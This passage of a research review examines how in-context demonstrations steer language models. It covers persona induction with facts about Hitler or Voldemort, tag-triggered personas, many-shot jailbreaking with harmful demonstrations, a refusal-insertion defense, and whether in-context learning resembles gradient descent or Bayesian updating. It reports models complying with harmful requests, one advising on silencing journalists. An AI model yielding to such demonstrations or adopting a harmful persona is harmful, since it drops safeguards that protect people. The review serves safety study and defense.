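The figure of six facts applies to one of the most famous people in history. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method and Llama model with 15 historical personas, five of them generic types such as an Athenian chronicler. On average, the model adopted the persona's identity only 10% of the time after six facts and 50% after 32. Adoption reached 80–100% for the more famous figures but stayed at 0% for the more obscure ones. Kim and colleagues found that adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. The choice of figures probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

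Berczi and colleagues also tried facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, which don't suggest a coherent person. Up to 90 of these examples produced essentially no change. This fits the idea from Xie and colleagues that in-context learning selects something the model already learned in pretraining. The idea is less useful for making predictions, because nobody has an independent measure of how coherent or well represented a persona is. Without one, it is easy to explain a failed experiment afterwards by saying that the model had no such persona.

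Susceptibility also varies with the combination of model and persona, so a single number can't describe how easily a model changes character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, with its alignment score falling only to between 70 and 80. But a single example based on the Terminator films produced the villain's identity in about 44% of GPT-4.1's answers, while Llama needed 32 examples to reach about 30%.

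A model can learn from demonstrations both a persona and the format that signals when to adopt it. Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of biographical facts about Hitler and ordinary assistant answers, and tagged the facts. Llama then answered as Hitler when the question had the tag, and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Tagging the ordinary answers instead reversed the pattern.

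### Counter-evidence against a trained persona

If demonstrations serve as evidence, they should be able to move a model out of a persona as well as into one. Berczi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on 90 facts about Hitler. They filled the input with ordinary assistant answers, such as ones pointing out that an AI has no physical form. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes.

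The later persona is harder to reverse, as they say, but the model may still have been responding to evidence. Before any counter-evidence, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five, or log-odds of about 0.9 and 4.6. Suppose the same counter-evidence lowers the log-odds by 3 nats in both cases. The first probability falls from 71% to 11%, a relative drop of 85%, and the second falls from 99% to 83%, a relative drop of 16%. These drops are not far from the measured pattern. The comparison is loose because the measured recovery is in alignment, not identity, but a change in the prior could be enough to explain the pattern.

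In the models with one or two passes of training, the first four to eight ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more likely, which doesn't fit the idea of a single running total of evidence. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and briefly triggered the persona, before the content of the answers counteracted it. If so, format and content were separate evidence with opposite effects.

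The other detail comes from a version of GPT-4.1 trained to adopt the persona only when a tag was present. Counter-evidence with the tag reduced adoption of the persona from 60% to 0%, while counter-evidence without the tag raised it to 72%. The model seems to have kept separate estimates for tagged and untagged text, so counter-evidence in one did not lower the estimate for the other. A similar separation might explain why Anthropic's 20 examples of refusal did so little against a long run of harmful demonstrations, though nobody has tested that.

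Training can also stop models from treating such facts as a cue. Gautam and colleagues trained the Gemma model to answer 200 inputs containing facts about Hitler as if the facts were absent. Afterwards it adopted none of the 44 identities, harmful or benign, and its alignment score was 100 throughout. Training on facts about Gandhi instead gave the same result. So a model can learn from one figure to ignore biographical context in general. But it also stops playing harmless characters, which some users want it to do.

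### How much a persona changes

A model that gives a villain's name may not behave like the villain. When a reader of *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* put the facts into a single user message, Llama often commented on the person described instead of answering as him. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing, and that persona induction by examples is "largely role-play". They still consider it a real adoption of the persona, but a different type from the one fine-tuning produces. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that facts in the input changed what Llama said but had little effect on what its activations represented as true.

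Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *PersonaScope* (2026), scored separately how firmly a model speaks as a persona and how far its behavior shifts on questions about values, including whether it still refuses harmful requests. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as the villain Voldemort whether the persona came from examples, a system prompt or fine-tuning. It gave advice on how a leader could silence critical journalists when the persona came from a system prompt or fine-tuning, but refused when it came from examples alone. Across all the combinations they tried, they found many cases where the model adopted an identity without changing its behavior, but none where its behavior changed a lot without the identity.

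Claude Haiku 4.5 barely took on the personas from the examples. It answered the identity questions as the usual assistant and rarely refused them. The researchers attribute this to Anthropic's character and safety training, which is plausible, though they could not compare versions of the model with and without that training.

Researchers dispute whether the persona reading also covers fine-tuning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) questions how consistent the misaligned persona is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on bad data does not produce a general evil persona. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and had an AI judge rate how evil their answers were to 2,000 ordinary user prompts. Prompts closer to the training data in the original model's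 activations tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil rating. By contrast, when they replaced fine-tuning with eight demonstrations of evil answers, the average correlation was +0.43.

The contrast with demonstrations is less informative than it seems. Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code in both cases, but the demonstrations were eight open-ended questions with evil answers and contained no insecure code. Testing whether in-context misbehavior also fades with distance would require measuring distance from those eight questions.

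### Comparing the persona and conflict readings

The persona reading says what a model infers from the examples, and the conflict reading says whether the model acts on it. They are therefore less opposed than they sound. Roughly,

probability of a harmful answer ≈ probability of adopting the character × probability that the character gives a harmful answer to this question

This leaves out harmful answers that the model would give anyway. More examples raise the first factor. Safety training can still keep the second factor low after the model has taken on the character, and the second factor limits how high the curve can go, much as the in-distribution probability does in Arora and colleagues' formula. When GPT-4.1 speaks as Voldemort but refuses to help silence journalists, the first factor is high and the second is low.

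The persona reading explains the results with biographical facts better than the conflict reading does, because those examples contain nothing unsafe. A conflict arises only when the model reaches a question that the character would answer badly, and by then the model has already inferred the character. The persona reading also explains why benign demonstrations make Llama and Gemma refuse more. On the conflict reading, benign demonstrations should have little effect, since an example of ordinary helpfulness doesn't create a conflict between safety and the context.

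The conflict reading better explains cases where models seem to make the same inference but behave differently. Llama and GPT-4.1 both identified as Hitler at least 90% of the time when given enough facts, yet Llama's alignment score fell much further. Something other than the choice of character must explain the difference, and the weight each model gives to safety is an obvious candidate.

Applying either reading to ordinary harmful demonstrations takes an extra step. The assistant in them usually has no name or biography, so a model that has adopted its character would still give the usual answer when asked who it is, and the tests that identify Hitler or Voldemort would not detect the change. Opinions on unrelated subjects are a better sign. The results of Afonin and colleagues suggest that these do change, but in at most about a quarter of answers. Long runs of harmful demonstrations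 raised Claude 2.0's compliance above one half in most categories. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and the number of examples differ, but a narrower lesson about harmful requests may well explain part of the compliance.

An experiment could separate the two readings by adding an instruction to prioritize safety after the model has taken on a harmful persona. If the instruction works as evidence about who is speaking, the model should stop identifying as the persona and give fewer harmful answers. If it changes only which objective takes priority, the model should still identify as the persona but refuse to give harmful answers. Afonin and colleagues showed that such an instruction reduces misaligned answers, but both readings predict that.

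## The implicit gradient descent account, in which demonstrations act as training steps

The implicit gradient descent account concerns how the network turns demonstrations into a different output, rather than what the model infers from them, which is the subject of the Bayesian and persona accounts. If reading demonstrations works like a training step, it is less puzzling that a few harmful ones can have so much effect, because fine-tuning on a few harmful examples also breaks safety training.

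The account begins with an exact algebraic result about a very simple network. Extending that result to a chat model that reads harmful dialogues takes several more steps, and not all of them are sound.

### A training step inside an attention layer

Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. Half its summed squared error on a set of examples is

L(w) = ½ × sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient, which is the rate at which this error changes with w, is the sum of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η. Starting from w = 0, one step gives

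w = η × sum of yᵢ·xᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x becomes

η × sum of yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

Attention can produce the same expression. An attention layer computes a key and a value for each earlier position and a query for the current one. It scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of that position's key and the query, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. Before this sum, ordinary attention applies a softmax, which makes the scores positive and sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are η·yᵢ and the query is x, linear attention outputs exactly the prediction above.

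Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the step size is 0.1. The training step moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1.0, so the prediction at x = 3 is 3.0. The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 and 6, and outputs 0.1 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 3.0.

The correct answer is 6, because both examples follow the rule y = 2x. One step covers half the distance from w = 0 to w = 2. A second step would bring the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

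### What trained transformers compute

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives this construction for inputs and outputs of any dimension. Each token holds an input and its target, and the layer changes the targets instead of a weight. In the example, it would change the targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the errors that remain once w is 1. The next layer can repeat the operation on the new targets, so a stack of layers can perform several steps.

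Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, without specifying a method for solving them. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, its learned weights also matched the construction. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer. The match was worse with softmax attention and the other standard parts of a transformer. They expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

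A single layer may take a gradient step because its architecture allows nothing better. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that for one layer of linear attention and regression data with standard Gaussian inputs, one gradient step gives the lowest possible training loss. The ideal predictor would have to invert a matrix computed from the inputs, and such a layer cannot do this. The paper also proves that the best layer still takes a linear-regression step when a nonlinear function generated the data, under some conditions on that function. The gradient step therefore reflects the limits of the architecture at least as much as the task, and a larger network does not have those limits.

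In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved two results about full transformers, including softmax attention. A fixed number of layers can compute the prediction that follows from one gradient step on one example. A transformer can also update a ridge regression, a standard direct method for fitting a line, one example at a time. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

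When they trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems, its predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact best fit, and much less well with a single gradient step. On the two examples above, least squares predicts 6 and one gradient step predicts 3. A deep network could still be taking many gradient steps, since enough of them lead to the least-squares answer, but its outputs would then match those of any other method that solves the problem. Wide, deep networks approached the ideal Bayesian prediction, so the gradient descent and Bayesian accounts can describe the same behavior on this task.

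### Which model takes the step

The regression results also concern a different kind of training from the one that matters for safety. They describe the training of a small linear model that exists only in the transformer's activations, whereas the safety argument needs demonstrations to act like fine-tuning of the language model itself. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that researchers have used "gradient descent" for both kinds of training.

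*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* makes the stronger claim that demonstrations act as fine-tuning of the language model. When gradient descent trains a layer, the change to its weights is a sum with one term per training example, each combining that example's input with an error signal. Applied to a new input, this sum has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Researchers call this second way of writing the same calculation a dual form.

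The study then runs the argument in reverse. It removes the softmax from a language model's attention and splits the output into a part from the request and a part from the demonstrations:

attention output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW)·q

Here q is the query, W₀ depends only on the text of the request, and ΔW depends only on the demonstrations. The study treats ΔW as the result of implicit fine-tuning and the demonstrations' value vectors as "meta-gradients".

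This is an approximation because it leaves out the softmax, which makes attention scores sum to one, so the demonstrations compete with the request's own text. If the demonstrations get 80% of the attention, the request's text keeps only 20%, so the demonstrations do not simply add a term to an unchanged W₀. The name "meta-gradient" also overstates the similarity to training. In real training, the error signals come from comparing the model's predictions with the correct answers. Here the values take the place of those error signals, but they are whatever the model's pretrained weights produce, and the algebra gives no reason for them to be errors.

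The study tested this likeness on two language models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using six classification tasks. For each task, the researchers either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned part of the attention weights on the same examples for one pass. In-context learning also corrected 86% and 89% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected. Both methods changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

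The overlap in correct answers is less impressive than it looks, because in-context learning in the smaller model was right on about three-quarters of all examples. In the same model, demonstrations worked much better than the training they were supposed to resemble. On one sentiment task, accuracy was 70.5% with neither fine-tuning nor demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. Demonstrations did better than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. A single pass of training on the examples is therefore a poor description of the effect of reading them.

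As further support, the researchers report that adding momentum, a common refinement of gradient descent, to a small model's attention raised the model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They acknowledge that the change also strengthens attention's preference for recent text, which could explain the gain without any gradient descent.

Deutch and colleagues found that untrained networks, which cannot learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on improved versions of the similarity measures. They also noted that a real gradient carries information back from later layers to earlier ones, whereas a model processing a prompt passes information only forward.

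### Rewriting the context as a change of weights

A later result applies to ordinary softmax attention and involves no approximation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at the part of each layer that follows attention and processes each position separately. Its first operation multiplies the attention output by a matrix of weights, W. Call the attention output a without the demonstrations and a + δ with them. The same result follows from leaving the input at a and changing the weights by

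ΔW = (Wδ)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because (W + ΔW)·a = Wa + Wδ. The matrix ΔW has rank one, which means it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Of all the changes to W that reproduce the shift, it is the smallest.

With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose the weight is 2 and the demonstrations raise the input from 1 to 1.5, so the output is 2 × 1.5 = 3. A weight of 3 would give the same output from the original input of 1, so the demonstrations have in effect raised the weight from 2 to 3.

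The same arithmetic applies to any text that changes the attention output, including random padding or a warning to be careful. Dherin and colleagues say it holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network. They also write the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, but note that any series of additions to a matrix can take this form if one chooses a suitable loss for each step. The loss need not involve predicting the demonstrations' replies. They recover a true least-squares step only with linear attention and specially chosen weights.

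The implied change also differs from token to token. If the same demonstrations raise another token's input from 2 to 2.2, the matching weight is 2.2 instead of 3. Fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every token, so the exact result does not make the prompt equivalent to a single fine-tuned model. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate changes with one fixed change in a one-layer network trained on regression, and the approximation became more accurate as they fitted it to more queries.

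In their regression experiments, the implied changes pointed in nearly the same direction as real gradient updates on the same examples and reduced the error at a similar rate. This is better evidence than the algebra because the experiments could have failed to show a match, but it comes from networks trained to do regression in context.

Other papers have extended the rewrite to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position, later layers and layer normalization, which rescales activations. Its result applies to the generation of one token, while a harmful answer runs to hundreds. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for a block modeled on Google's Gemma. These extensions make the rewrite apply to current chat models,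 but it is still no closer to being a training step.

The theoretical results differ in what they establish:

| Result | Where it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues' construction | Linear attention, squared error | Exact, but shows only that suitable weights exist |
| Mahankali and colleagues' proof | One trained layer of linear attention, Gaussian inputs | Exact for the best possible layer |
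| Akyürek and colleagues' theorems | Full transformers, linear regression | Show only that suitable weights exist |
| Dual form in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* | Pretrained language models with the softmax removed | Approximate |
| Dherin and colleagues' low-rank change | Almost any transformer and any context | Exact, but not in general a training step |

No entry in the table shows that a pretrained chat model takes a gradient step on the demonstrations it reads.

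### Harmful demonstrations as brief harmful fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues apply the account to safety. They argue that a run of harmful demonstrations amounts to a short period of harmful fine-tuning.

They first measured how the demonstrations change a model's activations. They plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful and benign requests without demonstrations, using the two directions along which these activations vary most as axes. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at its last token. In both models, the points lay among the harmful requests with one demonstration and on the benign side with 16. The points for the intermediate numbers fell between them in order.

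Chen and colleagues call the drift nearly linear, as if each demonstration pushed the activation further in the same direction. But they show the drift only in a figure and report no distances. The number of demonstrations also doubles from one cluster to the next, so evenly spaced clusters would mean that later demonstrations had less effect. In the regression networks that Dherin and colleagues studied, each additional example also changed the implied weights less than the one before.

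The other accounts would also predict a steady drift. A model that increasingly treats the assistant as compliant, or adopts a harmful persona, must represent that change somewhere, so its activations will shift too. The drift is therefore consistent with gradient descent but isn't evidence for it over the other accounts. The map also doesn't show what has changed, because the harmful and benign requests used to make it differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them.

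Position on the map does not settle the reply either. In Llama, the points had crossed fully to the benign side by 16 demonstrations, but with twice as many the model gave harmful answers to 63.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 74.8% of those in a second benchmark, AdvBench. For Qwen, the figures were 39.5% and 43.5%. (These rates come from the study's table. Its text instead gives 63.5% as Llama's peak, at 64 demonstrations, and 39.5% as the end of a rise in Qwen that starts from 22.0% at 32.)

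### What the derivation assumes

To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues write the request's activation after N demonstrations as the activation the model would have after a gradient step on them. They then approximate the effect of a small step:

new activation ≈ old activation − (η/N) × sum over demonstrations of (sensitivity of the activation to the weights × gradient of the loss)

The approximation is standard. Training the model with a small enough step would move its activations this way. But the first line of the derivation defines the effect of reading demonstrations as the effect of training on them, which is the claim in dispute. The study cites the low-rank result as support, but that result applies to every context and does not show that the implied change follows the gradient of the loss on harmful replies.

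The formula also doesn't explain why more demonstrations have more effect, because it divides by N and so averages the gradients. In the earlier example, averaging over the two pairs moves the weight from 0 to 0.5. Repeating each pair eight times, for 16 demonstrations, gives the same result. With varied examples, a larger N makes the average less noisy, but not systematically larger. The study's equation for real harmful fine-tuning instead sums the gradients, so the two formulas differ in how the effect scales with the number of examples, which is the property the theory is meant to explain.

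Summing the gradients would restore the growth, but with 16 demonstrations the step would move the weight to 8.0, far past the correct value of 2. The small-step approximation also becomes inaccurate when the total step is large, which is the case of most interest in long inputs.

A better version would treat the demonstrations as a sequence of small steps, each starting where the last one ended. The effect would then grow with the number of demonstrations, but more slowly as the remaining error shrank. This version would also fit Anthropic's curves, in which ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the exponent about the same. Similarly, in the simple linear model, starting twice as far from the target doubles the remaining error after any number of steps but does not change the rate at which it shrinks.

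The sequential version still does not by itself predict the curve Anthropic measured. When each step removes the same fraction of the error, the error falls exponentially, but the measured curve is a power law. Learning many things at different speeds can produce a power law, though Chen and colleagues derive neither the power law nor its exponent.

Softmax attention could be a simpler explanation for why the effect grows with the number of demonstrations. As demonstrations accumulate, they can draw a larger share of attention away from the request's own text. If each demonstration gets a tenth as much attention as all the non-demonstration text combined, one demonstration gets 9% of the total, 16 get 62% and 64 get 86%. The effect rises and then levels off without any training step.

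### A refusal placed after the request

The theory led Chen and colleagues to a defense. If harmful demonstrations push the model one way, an example of refusal should push it back. They append one fixed demonstration, in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, after the user's own request and before the model replies. With 32 harmful demonstrations, the share of harmful answers fell in all four models on both sets of requests:

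| Model | HarmBench, no defense | HarmBench, with defense | AdvBench, no defense | AdvBench, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% | 74.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% | 43.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

The defense held up as the number of harmful demonstrations rose to 256, where Llama's rate was no more than about 4%. It had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks went from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous went from 9.0% to 9.2%. The models apparently still answered the user's request, so the defense did not work simply by distracting them from it.

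Chen and colleagues' explanation for this success, that the refusal adds a corrective shift to the activation of the user's request, cannot be right as written. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a refusal that comes after the request cannot change the request's activations. If the researchers redrew their map with the defense in place, the point for the request's last token would still be on the benign side, in the same place as before, even though the model would now almost always avoid a harmful answer.

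The added refusal can affect only later positions, including those where the model writes its reply. At the reply positions, attention can draw on the harmful demonstrations, the request and the refusal. The demonstrations and the refusal might oppose each other there, as the theory requires, but the study took no measurements there.

Chen and colleagues also tried the same refusal at other positions in Llama's input. The last column converts the HarmBench rates into changes in log-odds:

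| Position of the refusal | Harmful answers | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | |
| Start of the input | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Middle of the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| After the user's request | 4.2% | −3.7 |

They attribute the strength of a single refusal to an unusually large and concentrated gradient, which they say arises because safety training maps many harmful requests to similar refusals. But the refusal is the same text in all three positions, and its position would not affect its contribution to a sum or average of gradients taken from the same starting weights. Training on the examples in sequence would give a late example more influence, but this alone probably does not explain the gap between 0.2 and 3.7 nats.

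The refusal's position right after the request may explain its effect. Anthropic's short warning, part of which came after the input, likewise moved Claude 2.0 toward refusal far more than 20 examples of refusal did. A refusal just before the reply is recent, shows the model how to respond, and may mark the request as one to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not test placing the refusal between the last harmful demonstration and the user's request, which would show whether it must follow the request or only be close to the reply.

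The defense is useful regardless of why it works. The theory suggested the right kind of example to add, but it did not predict that the example would have so little effect elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

The comparison with real fine-tuning has some force because a small amount of it does remove refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three chat models on 100 harmful questions with answers. They then trained each damaged model on a single example of refusal, repeated for ten passes. They also tested what happened when the original models learned harmless tasks instead. A classifier measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

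| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| After one further example of refusal | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| After training on school mathematics only | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| After training on database queries only | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| After training on dialogue summaries only | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |

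Even fewer harmful examples may be enough. Zhang, He and colleagues cite earlier work in which five training passes over ten such examples compromised one of OpenAI's GPT models.

Demonstrations show a broadly similar pattern, in which a few harmful examples can outweigh extensive safety training and one refusal can counteract many harmful examples. Chen and colleagues took their refusal from this study, where an algorithm had picked it out of 256 candidates as a good training example. The same text therefore restored refusals both as training data and in a prompt.

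The effects differ in size, however. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples brought Llama and Qwen above 95%, while up to 256 harmful demonstrations brought them to at most 63.5% and 39.5% on HarmBench. The studies used different requests and classifiers, so the gap is only approximate. Reading a demonstration once is not necessarily equivalent to training on one example, especially when training makes several passes over it. Assuming a different step size can make the account fit almost any difference in strength.

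A difference in direction is harder to reconcile with this account than a difference in size, because changing the step size cannot turn an increase into a decrease. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks made all three models comply with more harmful requests, but in Dai and Patel's experiments, benign demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B comply with fewer. If reading an example had the same effect as training on it, both should change compliance in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect, because the fine-tuning taught narrow tasks, which may do more damage, while the demonstrations included general chat.

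Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on their demonstrations and compare the resulting change in its activations with the drift they observed. For harmful requests, the likeness to fine-tuning is therefore only an analogy so far. To support a claim about mechanism, the two changes would have to point in the same direction, and match more closely than the changes produced by any two methods of making a model comply.

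## Whether language models really learn in context by Bayes or by gradient descent

Other researchers have compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on the same examples, but on harmless tasks. Some have also checked whether models follow rules that any Bayesian learner must follow. Most of these tests use sentiment labels, news topics or coin flips, and many use base models, so they give little direct evidence about refusals. They do help test whether either account describes pretrained language models at all, and an account that fails on coin flips is unlikely to be exactly right about harmful requests.

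### What a transformer can do and what a trained one does

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some setting of a transformer's weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining make them equivalent on any well-defined task. The gradient-step constructions prove only the weaker claim, but a theory of harmful demonstrations requires something close to the stronger one.

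Experiments with small trained networks do not settle how language models learn in context, because researchers trained those networks only on sequences of regression examples in the same format as the test. A language model instead trains on ordinary text and picks up in-context learning along the way.

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues also requires unusual weights. Its key and query matrices have some ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whose vectors hold 4,096 numbers, more than 99.99% of the entries in those matrices and about 75% of the entries in the value matrix would be zero. Shen and colleagues found that a much smaller share of LLaMA-7B's actual weights were close to zero.

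This rules out the literal construction but not every equivalent of it, because the number of zero weights depends on the choice of coordinates. If we mix the coordinates of every vector and adjust the weights to compensate, a simple linear-attention network still computes the same function, but hardly any of its weights are zero.

GPT-J's ability to classify news from examples barely changed over a stretch of its pretraining, although its weights kept changing. A theory of in-context learning therefore has to work for a wide range of weights, and a proof about one special setting of the weights is not enough.

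### Shuffling the examples

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were equivalent to it, shuffling the demonstrations would never change the output. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied far more between orders when the examples were in the prompt than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.

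They also fine-tuned the model on the same one to eight examples for 200 passes and compared its ten most probable next tokens with its in-context predictions. The two overlapped less than two sets of in-context predictions did when only the order of the examples differed.

That result is weaker than it looks because fine-tuned versions of the model with different step sizes and training lengths also mostly disagreed with each other, so in-context learning had no single gradient descent result to match.

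In-context learning and fine-tuning differ more clearly in accuracy. Fine-tuning on eight examples got 42% of the news topics right, and fine-tuning on 512 got 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with only a few examples. With harmful requests, fine-tuning seems to gain more from each example, since training on 100 harmful examples raised compliance more than 256 demonstrations did. Gradient descent with a single step size cannot account for both results.

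These objections only partly apply to the regression version of the theory, because it concerns a small model inside the network rather than the whole network. Shen and colleagues looked for such a model by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, and the gap remained. They could not search every subset of the weights, so such a model could still exist elsewhere.

Deutch and colleagues found a fault in the measurements behind the stronger claim. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* rescaled the attention outputs to equal length before comparing how fine-tuning and demonstrations changed them. The rescaling leaves a trace of the original output in both changes, which makes them look alike. Two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as large as the original output, would have a similarity of 0.25, higher than either similarity the study reported. Without the rescaling,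 the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

Deutch and colleagues then tried a form of training that follows the direction in which information moves through a transformer. Each layer predicted the next token itself and learned only from its own error. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17. They still consider the scores low, though a looser correspondence remains possible. On a corrected measure of how attention patterns change, the trained network scored higher than the untrained ones on three of five tasks.

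### The same test applied to Bayes

Sensitivity to the order of demonstrations counts against both full-batch gradient descent and a Bayesian who assumes independent draws from an unknown but fixed source. This Bayesian makes the same predictions whatever the order, because independent pieces of evidence add up to the same total. Conversely, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any predictions that treat data as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, match those of some Bayesian of this kind.

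Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. It requires that a model's prediction for the next observation equal its prediction for any later one. Any observations the model generates in between contain no new information about the source, so they should not change the prediction on average.

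Suppose a coin has landed on heads 7 times in 10. A Bayesian who started with no preference among the possible biases puts the chance of heads next at 8/12, or 2/3. If the Bayesian then invents a flip using that estimate and updates on it, the estimate rises to 9/13 with probability 2/3 (heads) or falls to 8/13 with probability 1/3 (tails). The average of the two new estimates, weighted by those probabilities, is still 2/3.

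Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. When generating 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. The main exception was GPT-4, the newest model tested, which failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task written in words about symptoms and disease.

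The researchers conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They have falsified the exact version, but they also point out that small errors add up over a long run. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it makes at least one error in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. A model could therefore be close to Bayesian at each step and still fail the longer test. This drift matters less for harmful demonstrations, because someone else writes them and the model only reads them.

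### Coin flips and switched labels

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with the correct Bayesian answer. All the models initially favored heads. Telling a base model the coin's bias hardly helped, and it still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing it just three flips improved its predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

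They then switched the coin partway through, with 50 flips at 75% heads followed by 50 at 25%. A standard Bayesian update did not match the models' predictions, but a version that gradually forgets did. It keeps a running count of heads and tails and multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. A γ of 1 means no forgetting. The best-fitting values were:

| Model | γ, base version | γ, instruction-tuned version |
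|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Most of these models discount earlier flips more heavily than Gupta and colleagues suggest when they describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. The counts can never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight flips for the base Llama model and about two for the tuned one, so the tuned model accumulates little evidence. The researchers say they are describing the models' predictions, and do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian inside.

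Later results also show models following the evidence without matching the Bayesian answer. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asked them to predict the next. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100%. Some of that overconfidence may come from asking for a single prediction. The best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model can give that answer a high probability without misjudging the coin.

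Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested the effect of demonstration order on real classification tasks with Llama and Falcon models. They gave the models correct labels followed by the same number of flipped ones, the reverse, or the two kinds in alternation. By the end, the models had seen equal numbers of correct and flipped labels, but their predictions differed with the order and favored whichever kind had come last. Harmful demonstrations likewise had the most effect when they came last.

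The same study also tested whether examples can overcome what a model learned in pretraining. When all the labels were flipped, models predicted the flipped labels significantly better than chance. However, they remained less certain than with correct labels, and the gap seemed to stop shrinking as more examples were added. Kossen and colleagues conclude that pretraining has a permanent effect that examples cannot overcome.

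This would contradict the simple Bayesian account, in which enough evidence overcomes any prior above zero. But the experiments stopped at the models' input limits, and slow progress up to that point can look like a plateau. Accuracy above chance also means that the examples often outweighed the pretrained preference in the strict sense, even though some uncertainty remained.
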